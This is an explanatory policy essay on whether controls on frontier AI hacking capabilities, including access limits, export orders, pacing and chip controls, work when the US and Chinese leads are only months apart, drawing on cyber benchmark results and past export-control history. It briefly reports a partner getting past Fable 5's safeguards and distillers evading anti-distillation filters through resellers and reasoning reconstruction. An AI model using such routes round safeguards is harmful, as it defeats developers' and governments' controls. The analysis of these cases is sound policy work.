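# Do controls on frontier AI and cyber capabilities need a large lead, or can they also work between near-equal rivals?

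## What is the disagreement about?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 some of them became about as good at breaking into computers as the best human hackers, and their developers and the US government began to limit who could use them. These limits are a form of capability control, which is any measure that restricts who has a capability, who may use it, or how fast its owner develops it. Some people who work on AI policy think capability controls help only while the party that imposes them is well ahead of its rivals. Others think they can also help when the rivals are nearly level.

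In April 2026, the American AI developer Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners only, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). The model could find flaws in software and combine them into attacks without human help. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, two researchers at Georgetown University, wrote in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that OpenAI was already near the same level, and that the Chinese developer Z.ai had since published a model that, according to early research, may match the American ones in cybersecurity.

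So Anthropic gave up sales to withhold a capability that its competitors would have within months, which gained it a few months on them at most. It may have gained more in other ways. Its partners had time to fix their software, and people who cannot build a frontier model, such as criminal gangs, had to wait until someone offered them one. The disagreement is over how much those other gains are worth, and whether any of them remain when the rival is barely behind.

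### Flaws, fixes and open weights

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. For example, a mail server might fail to check the length of incoming messages, so that an overlong message overwrites part of the server's memory and makes the machine run the sender's instructions. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only the machines on which someone installs it. While no patch exists, the flaw is called a zero-day because the software's maker has had zero days to fix it.

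When a model finds a vulnerability in software, an attacker can exploit the flaw and the software's maker can patch it. Much therefore depends on who gets to use the model first.

A developer's control over a model also depends on how it offers the model. Most frontier developers keep a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) on their own servers and answer requests over the internet. These developers can turn away customers, refuse particular requests and keep records of what users do, although Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, cautions that a large number of users may make this impractical. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify the resulting open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

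### Four kinds of control

An access restriction is a developer's decision to offer a model, or its strongest functions, only to selected users. The release of Mythos Preview is an example. The government may also influence the decision. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners.

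An export control on a model is a legal order that keeps the model from foreigners. The US government issued one on 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to suspend all use of two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for its customers. Fable was the version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, and the government acted after a partner company found a way around them. Anthropic replied that the trick was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. After two weeks the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

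Export controls on inputs are older. The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These rules limit how much computing power a rival has for training and running new models, but they don't cover existing models. In testimony to the US Senate on behalf of Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

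The remaining kind is pacing, which means deliberately developing AI capabilities more slowly than one could. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed it in September 2026. Under the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), training continues, but companies take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) gives a more measurable version, in which laboratories cap the computing power they use for research but keep selling their existing models.

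These controls affect a lead in different ways. Pacing shortens it by however long the leader delays its next model while the follower carries on. Chip controls slow the follower, which creates a lead or lengthens an existing one. Access restrictions and export controls on models fall between the two. They cost the developer revenue, but the developer still has the model and can keep improving it. They may even protect the lead a little, because a follower without access cannot use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic counts restrictions on model access among the measures that would keep China behind.

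The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and to widen its lead at the same time. These goals are in tension, but they are compatible if chip controls add months to the lead faster than slowing down uses them up, which is an empirical question.

### Denying the rival, gaining time, keeping out third parties

Someone who imposes a control may want to deny the capability to a rival, to gain time for repairs before attackers get it, or to keep it from third parties, meaning anyone who could not develop it alone. Besides states, Lohn lists criminals after money, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and disgruntled insiders as attackers, and says most of the non-state attackers have far less skill than a state's own hackers.

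A hypothetical example shows how these purposes differ. Two developers, A and B, work in rival countries and have equally good models. Both models can find the same zero-day in the software that hospitals use for patient records. A has to decide whether to sell its model to the public.

If A wants to deny the capability to B, withholding the model achieves nothing, because B has the same thing already.

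Controls can still allow time for repairs. A can lend its model to the company that makes the hospital software. Suppose the company finds the flaw and writes a patch in two weeks, and the hospitals take ten more weeks to install it. After those twelve weeks, no one, including B's hackers, can use the flaw against them. B could attack in the meantime, but it could do so whatever A decided.

Suppose there is also a gang that extorts money from hospitals and can't train a model. If A sells to anyone from the first day, the gang has up to twelve weeks to attack unprotected hospitals. If A and B both screen their customers, the gang has to wait for an equally good open-weight model. If one is published in the ninth month, the hospitals will have had their patch for about six months.

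Parity between A and B has therefore defeated only the attempt at denial, but it has also made A dependent on B. If B publishes its weights in the first week, the gang can start at once, and A's restraint will have done almost nothing for the hospitals. Rivals and third parties are also hard to separate in practice. Lohn notes that criminal groups often live under the protection of a state, sometimes take direction from it, and sometimes consist of its own hackers earning money on the side. If B's government shelters the gang, it may see little reason to screen customers to protect the hospitals.

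Keeping a capability from third parties gets harder with time, even when every rival cooperates. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can currently do, from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of reproducing any given level of performance falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Chip controls can therefore limit how many parties compete at the frontier, but they cannot permanently keep a fixed capability from criminals.

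She proposes treating the interval as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already made a similar argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that controls on the spread of AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that society should also work to reduce the harm a capability can do once it has spread.

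### How close is a near-peer?

A lead is the time, usually given in months, that a follower needs to match what the leader can do now. Its size varies a good deal with the ability measured. Parrack puts the American lead over China at a few months in research and several years in computing power. Lohn thinks that a government with secret data and tools could stay ahead in AI for hacking without leading in AI generally. He adds that even a model that is better in every respect gives no advantage at a task so simple that a worse model is good enough. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, is right to ask which capabilities any claimed lead covers, how large it is and how long it will last.

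Whether a lead is large enough depends on what the control is supposed to do. A competitor is a near-peer with respect to a control when its lag in the relevant capability is shorter than the time the control would need to achieve its purpose.

Suppose that L is six months. For the maker of a web browser that updates itself automatically, T may be only weeks. Anthropic, which is an interested party, reports that the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month with Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. Six months is enough in this case, so the competitor is not a near-peer. Power stations and waterworks take longer to patch. Ji and Lohn, writing in CyberScoop, describe these systems as fragile, short of staff and unable to stop running. If operators need eighteen months to install their patches, the same competitor is a near-peer. It is also a near-peer if the purpose is pacing,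 because Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for research on keeping AI systems under control. If the purpose is to deny a rival the capability forever, T has no end, so any rival that will eventually catch up counts as a near-peer.

Controls meant to keep out third parties depend on how long it takes before any supplier, of whatever nationality, offers the capability to people the others have refused. The strongest rival's lag may therefore be the wrong number for the comparison.

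Near-peers can be companies as well as states. OpenAI was a near-peer of Anthropic when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and a customer turned away by one company may go to the other. A government can bind two companies in its country to the same rule, but no authority above the United States and China can do the same for them. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and says that some forms of such coordination are legally difficult without government support.

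### The two positions

In its strongest form, the lead-only position holds that every control loses the party that adopts it some sales, speed or goodwill. That loss is justified only if the control changes what a rival can do for long enough to matter, and a rival a few months behind will catch up before then. A close race also leads companies to release models sooner and test them less, and makes governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Negotiation is harder too, since a rival who is level has less reason to make concessions. On this view, the sensible order is to build a large lead first, through chip controls and measures against distillation, and then use it for safety.

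Anthropic comes closest to holding the full view. It wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, to give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for the technology. But it also supports talks with Chinese experts now, and it says only that the prospects are best with a large lead, not that controls require one. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei applies the same reasoning to the pace of development, saying that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. It also reports President Trump's harsher conclusion that America must not slow down at all.

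Defenders of the near-peer position argue that a control can be worthwhile without holding a rival back, as long as repairs finish before the capability reaches people who would misuse it, and some repairs are quick. Rivals of equal strength also face the same criminals and terrorists, so each has its own reasons to keep dangerous tools from them. If both rivals accept the same limit, neither falls behind the other by keeping it, which removes the main disadvantage of restraint. On this view, a large lead is useful but not necessary, and pursuing one may use up time that both sides could have spent on repairs.

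No single author here defends all of that. Toner argues for short delays but grants that the time gained may prove too short if AI advances very fast. Lohn cautiously supports shared limits, writing that even adversary nations may agree to refuse service to terrorists and some kinds of criminals. Brookings, a Washington research institute, has run a dialogue with Tsinghua University since 2019, and its American and Chinese members have examined whether their two countries could coordinate against such misuse. Parrack argues that the United States can pace itself even though its research lead is only a few months. He belongs to this camp only in part, because his argument still depends on a large lead, an American advantage in computing power of about nine to one.

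The disagreement is partly about what a country loses if its lead shrinks. Anthropic expects that a government could field a new military capability within weeks, in which case even a brief Chinese lead would be dangerous. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, disputes this assumption of near-immediate spread, along with Anthropic's belief that only a year or two remains. If armies and industries take years to absorb a new model, a rival that catches up for a few months gains much less from it, and the leader can give up more of its lead to work on safety.

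## How large is the American lead over China, and what keeps it open?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. The measurements differ because researchers test different abilities and count the months in different ways.

The broadest comparison comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, Chinese models have reached a given score an average of seven months after American models, with a minimum lag of four months and a maximum of 14.

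Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in an earlier Epoch analysis from October 2025. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so this is largely a comparison with China too, over a shorter period. Four months may be an underestimate, though. Edwards and Emberson also put the gap at 8 index points, and according to Epoch AI the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gain takes about seven months.

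The figures from late 2026 are higher. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch estimate that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and said the gap could grow to nine months. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. An executive quoted in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* had predicted in July that the gap would soon vanish, but so far it hasn't.

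### How good are Chinese models at hacking?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking ability separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Both attempted 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, such as finding a flaw or working out what a compiled program does. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best American models from February, a lag of four months. V4-Pro lagged by five months.

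AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. Even so, a lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

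Those results don't cover the newest American models. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, showed some of the largest increases in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. A Chinese model that had matched the best American model from February by June might take much longer to match the ones from April.

An early test of this came in July, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies partly on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The model has to build a working exploit for each flaw, with milestones that range from crashing the program to making it run the attacker's instructions. K3 scored 32%,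 against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never reached the last milestone, which the best American models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. An attacker can run the model again after a failure, so K3's single success matters more than its average suggests. AISI estimates that one full run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. If K3 costs about the same, ten attempts would cost less than $1,000. The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because it has no defenders and the testers deliberately built a path through it.

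*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the testers switched off the American models' safeguards. The comparison therefore shows what these models can do for their developers and chosen partners. A criminal who buys ordinary access gets a model that refuses many requests to carry out attacks, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. The gap between K3 and the American models he can buy is therefore smaller than the scores suggest.

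In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the analyst Chris McGuire puts K3 about six months behind in hacking. The gap between American companies is far smaller. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI took less than a month to match Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic was withholding. GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's hardest short tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. It also completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts.

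### Why do some tests show parity?

In August 2026, Z.ai published results that put its Chinese model GLM-5.3 about level with Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on one cyber test and well behind it on two others. The economics newsletter Noahpinion quotes the figures, which nobody outside Z.ai had verified. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in code and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a separate test with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

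One explanation is that Chinese models are closer to American ones at finding flaws than at turning them into attacks. Another is that CyberGym has become too easy to separate the best models. When two models both solve about five-sixths of the tasks, only the remaining sixth can show a difference.

Developers can also tune a model for public benchmarks, which makes it look better than it is on unfamiliar tasks. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* gave this explanation for CAISI's May 2026 results for a DeepSeek model, which did worse on tests that outsiders had not seen. The commenter conceded that a less charitable reader would notice that only the US government could run those tests. AISI's involvement in the K3 assessment partly answers that suspicion, although Britain is hardly neutral.

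Some claims of parity are instead based on users' votes. The website Arena ranks models by having users choose between two models' answers. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's coding ranking in July, a week before the joint assessment found it well behind at hacking. Users' votes are useful evidence of which model people will want to buy, but most users never ask for anything as hard as a browser exploit.

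### What release dates leave out

Most estimates count from the day a model is released to customers, but a laboratory may have used it for months by then. Noahpinion writes that Anthropic finished training Mythos in January 2026 and released it internally in February. GLM-5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview's April release but about seven months after Mythos finished training, and it still trailed on exploits. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, adds about two months to the usual estimate to account for this delay, since Chinese laboratories tend to release their models quickly. That would raise Epoch's average from seven months to about nine.

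The estimates also measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, but the lead that matters for a control is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, draws this distinction and notes that the second figure is a forecast, which depends on assumptions about computing power and talent. Anything that slows Chinese developers from now on will make the true lead longer than the measured lag.

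### How much computing power does each side have?

Computing power, or compute, is the main American advantage. Estimates of its size vary, but all of those cited here put the United States ahead. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of total capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about six to one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses about five to one. Parrack gives about nine to one, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, about 16 to one.

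These ratios measure different things. RAND adds up all the compute in each country, including the chips that serve customers. According to ChinaTalk, IFP compares the top laboratories and includes the compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. If China's chips are spread more thinly across companies, the ratio between laboratories will exceed the ratio between countries. The date also matters, because both countries are still building quickly. Such differences could easily explain the gap between nine to one and 16 to one, which is less than a factor of two. 80,000 Hours puts American chip production at about 50 times China's, but China also uses many chips that it did not make.

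People often expect China's other resources to make up for the shortage. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that electricity is of little use for AI without advanced chips and memory, which China lacks. She also doubts that returning researchers will be decisive, because 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025.

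### How much does distillation recover?

IFP has tried to convert its compute ratio into a lead in months. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the previous step took, so a given ratio should correspond to a roughly fixed amount of time. IFP calculates that 16 times the compute should yield a lead of about 13 months. It then uses published experiments to estimate that Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 months of that through distillation. The remaining lead of 6.5 months is close to what Epoch observes.

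A sixteenfold compute ratio is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to 3.25 months. Distillation's 6.5 months equal two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The table applies the same rate to the other compute ratios and subtracts an observed lag of seven months.

| Compute ratio | Lead expected from compute | Months left for distillation and other help to explain |
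|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 (IFP) | 13.0 months | 6.0 |
| 9 to 1 (Parrack) | 10.3 months | 3.3 |
| 6.4 to 1 (RAND) | 8.7 months | 1.7 |
| 5 to 1 (AI Futures Project) | 7.5 months | 0.5 |

The estimate depends heavily on the ratio. IFP is probably right to compare laboratories, since they train the models. But if the real lag is nine months, as ChinaTalk believes, even a ratio of 16 to one leaves only four months to explain.

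The evidence on distillation is thin. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. The experiment shows that distillation can work very well, but it doesn't measure how many months a large model gains from a rival's answers to long programming tasks. Saif Khan, a former US official, also estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. But ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* notes that his think tank is affiliated with IFP, so his figure may not be independent support.

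Several writers think such estimates are too high. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that a stronger model's outputs are a good starting point for teaching a model to reason, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said distillation can improve a model only so far and pointed to Chinese laboratories' own published innovations. Some evidence does support the higher estimates. In July, the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, told staff that the company would not distil rivals' models and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result.

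Distillation is only one way to benefit from the leader's work. Frontier laboratories pay high prices for new training data and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. ChinaTalk says the sellers often offer the same material to more buyers at far lower prices some months later. Chinese laboratories can also read published research, hire people who know how a rival works, or steal secrets. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that used public information to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

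The effect of theft is the hardest of these to measure in months because it depends on what is stolen. A stolen training technique might save some experiments, while stolen weights would give the thief the whole model at once, even if the thief had little compute.

ChinaTalk infers that all this help is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. That fits poorly with its other correction, because if China is really nine months behind and gains more than 6.5 months from following, it would otherwise be over 15 months behind, more than IFP's ratio predicts. A reasonable reading is that American help is worth several months, with distillation probably the largest part, and that nobody can yet separate the parts with much confidence. The same uncertainty affects forecasts of what China would do if American laboratories slowed down, because China would then have less to copy.

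### Can American laboratories stop distillation?

American labs have reason to try to stop distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, given its scale. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Distillers especially want the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because a student model learns more from that than from the answer itself. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning and use automatic filters to detect bulk collection. Anthropic has also begun to charge for requests that its model refuses.

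Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and that the measures may cost the company 5 to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both companies are describing their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them.

Some ways around the defences against distillation already exist. Resellers offer Chinese customers access to Claude through foreign addresses, and a few sell the resulting conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Programming is especially hard to protect, as ChinaTalk explains. A model that edits files and runs tests on the customer's machine has to reveal each action, and the distiller can check whether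 the finished code works. Since writing exploits is a form of programming, the defences may be weakest for the capability that worries governments most.

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill models and that broader policy may be necessary. Even if the measures only partly succeed, they could add months to the lead, but they are too recent for any effect to appear in the benchmarks.

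### Do chip controls slow China down?

The Netherlands and the United States have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019. Since December 2024, the United States has also banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours.

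China therefore still depends on American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to provide about two-thirds of its AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese firms have bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits, and smugglers bring in better ones. One smuggling network relabelled Nvidia's top chips with an invented brand and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth. The largest channel is renting, because the rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but did not stop those companies from using them in data centres abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on servers they had rented there.

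The best evidence that the controls work comes from what happened when governments closed some of these channels. After Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. In November 2026, after the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting, Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, had postponed releases for lack of advanced chips. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without controls.

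If IFP's rate is right, halving the compute available to Chinese laboratories would add a little over three months to the American lead. Anthropic hopes to reach a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes and stopping distillation. The lower end is plausible on IFP's numbers, because a compute ratio of 16 to one gives a 13-month lead once distillation stops. But a 24-month lead would require a ratio of about 170 to one, unless American laboratories can use AI to speed up their research much more than Chinese laboratories can.

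Critics object that the controls push China to develop substitutes, which makes the controls less effective over time. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips and adapting its software to run on them. Epoch AI finds that Chinese hardware is catching up, although Huawei's system for linking chips carries less than half as much data as Nvidia's. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell China more chips so that its developers keep using American technology, which would also benefit Nvidia.

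China's substitutes for Nvidia's chips are still far behind. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at no more than 2 petaflops (thousand trillion calculations per second) and Nvidia's Rubin R200 at 35 to 50, depending on the type of work. China could compensate by making more chips, but it needs foreign machines to do so. Khan's institute projects that if sales of chipmaking tools to China stopped now, China would make about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s.

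Selling China more chips also probably would not end its search for substitutes. When Washington approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect China's own chip industry. The controls may well speed up China's effort to build that industry, which it would pursue anyway, but the work takes years, and in the meantime the controls leave Chinese laboratories with less compute.

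## What happens when a government restricts technology that others can supply?

In American export law, an item has "foreign availability" when buyers can get something comparable from suppliers beyond the reach of US controls. Restricting the American version then takes business away from American sellers without depriving buyers of much.

### How does the foreign availability test work?

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sets out its test for foreign availability in *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*.

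If the bureau refuses an American company a licence to sell precision lathes to a factory in China, the company has 90 days to object that China can get such lathes anyway. It must show that China makes them itself or can buy them from a third country, and that the maker is outside American jurisdiction. The foreign lathes must be comparable in function, technical approach, performance and service life, and there must be enough of them to meet China's military needs, so that American ones would add little to its strength.

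If the Secretary of Commerce accepts the claim, he normally approves the sale and may also remove the control. The President can overrule him on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the foreign supplier's government to cut off the supply. So when other suppliers undercut a control, officials can either drop it or persuade those suppliers to join it.

This test does not suit open-weight models well. A foreign factory can make only a limited number of lathes, but anyone can copy a published model, so a single good Chinese model meets the quantity condition as soon as it is released. The remaining question is whether the model is comparable, which varies with the task. For example, Kimi K3 came closer to the best American models at attacking a simulated network than at writing browser exploits.

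The procedure is also slow relative to AI progress. The Secretary has four months to rule on a company's claim, and the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by roughly four to seven months. By the time he ruled, the model might no longer be worth controlling.

### Why did the supercomputer limits keep rising?

In the 1990s the United States restricted sales of powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, mainly because weapons designers use them to simulate nuclear explosions. Officials measured a computer's power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a licence above a set threshold. The threshold was hard to set because ordinary computers kept getting faster.

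In *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study for the US government, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart argued that a control on computers is defensible only if its threshold lies between two limits. The lower limit is the most computing power that a rival can get whatever the government does. The upper limit is the least computing power, above that level, that some important military use requires. A threshold below the lower limit burdens sellers without denying the rival anything, and one above the upper limit lets the rival buy a machine good enough for the use that worries officials.

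Suppose a foreign laboratory can freely obtain 5,000 MTOPS of computing power, and a program for detecting submarines needs 10,000. Any threshold between those figures prevents the laboratory from running the program. If the laboratory can freely obtain 12,000 MTOPS three years later, no threshold will prevent it from running the program. Officials must then find another important use that needs more than 12,000, or give up the control.

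The study put the lower limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and projected that it would reach 7,000 by 1997. It found many American military uses at around 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 or more. In early 1996 the Clinton administration let civilian customers in China, Russia and about 50 other countries buy machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. The limit for military customers was 2,000. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, complained in 1998 that the study had offered little evidence on what these countries could do with the machines.

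The threshold for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in six years, reaching 12,300 MTOPS in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in 2002.

American companies dominated the computer market, so foreign competitors were only a small part of the reason US controls on computer exports weakened. American companies sold so many mid-sized servers, often through resellers, that nobody could keep track of them, and buyers could add more processors later. By the end of the 1990s, people could also link cheap personal computers into a cluster with free software. Some military uses still needed more power than any freely available machine had, but a limit on each machine could not stop a buyer from connecting several. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office judged the control system ineffective, partly because buyers could connect machines in this way.

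The same framework can apply to AI models. The lower limit is the ability of the best open-weight model, and the upper limit is the next level of ability at which attacks become much more harmful. In July 2026 there was still some gap between the two limits for writing browser exploits, but a very small one for finding simple flaws. Officials revised the computer thresholds every year or two, but they would have to revise a threshold for models every few months. They would also first have to agree on which ability to measure.

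### Does the failure of encryption controls carry over to AI?

Encryption was even harder to control than computers because it is only software. For most of the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export strong encryption, so the products they sold abroad often used weaker 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found such a key in eight days by trying possible values on borrowed computers.

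Foreign companies were free to sell stronger encryption products, which would normally have been an argument for lifting the American export control. In 1996 President Clinton declared that the foreign availability rules did not apply to encryption, arguing that American exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. His order, reprinted in *Sec. 4604* of the U.S. Code, allowed the Commerce Secretary to consider foreign products but did not require it.

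Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the controls failed anyway. Academic papers and open-source software spread the knowledge, industry objected, and the government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000. The controls may have made some foreign messages easier for American intelligence to read in the meantime, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old, weak export-grade keys.

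Woodward and Rogoyski see the same problem in open-weight models, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. The comparison with encryption works less well for closed models. A skilled programmer could write strong encryption from a published paper, but training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, and the developer of a closed model can still refuse customers.

### How did the AI Diffusion Rule deal with open-weight models?

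In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to model weights and capped the computing power that most countries could import. The controls on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. American companies and those from certain allied countries could still send these weights abroad, except to countries under an arms embargo, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

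The rule exempted all open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, which in effect built a foreign availability test into the control. At the time, the largest open-weight model from a major developer was Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download and which was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The rule's threshold was about 2.6 times that amount.

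This fits Goodman and Wolcott's framework well, because the control would have narrowed automatically as the lower limit rose. But any developer could have raised the lower limit by publishing a stronger model. An American company barred from selling its best weights to a Chinese buyer could still have published them for everyone, including that buyer.

The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of ability, because distillation lets a company reach a given ability with less computing power. An open-weight model might therefore match a closed one with far fewer operations, and the control would stay in place after it had lost its purpose.

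Nobody found out how this would work in practice, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* notes that the government promised a replacement. None had appeared when the government next restricted a model.

### What did the government order in June 2026?

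On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei at Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. Commerce had previously used these letters to block chip sales to China, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone,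 though its older models stayed available.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern Time | Anthropic receives the letter and switches off both models worldwide |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts listed partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only |
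| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

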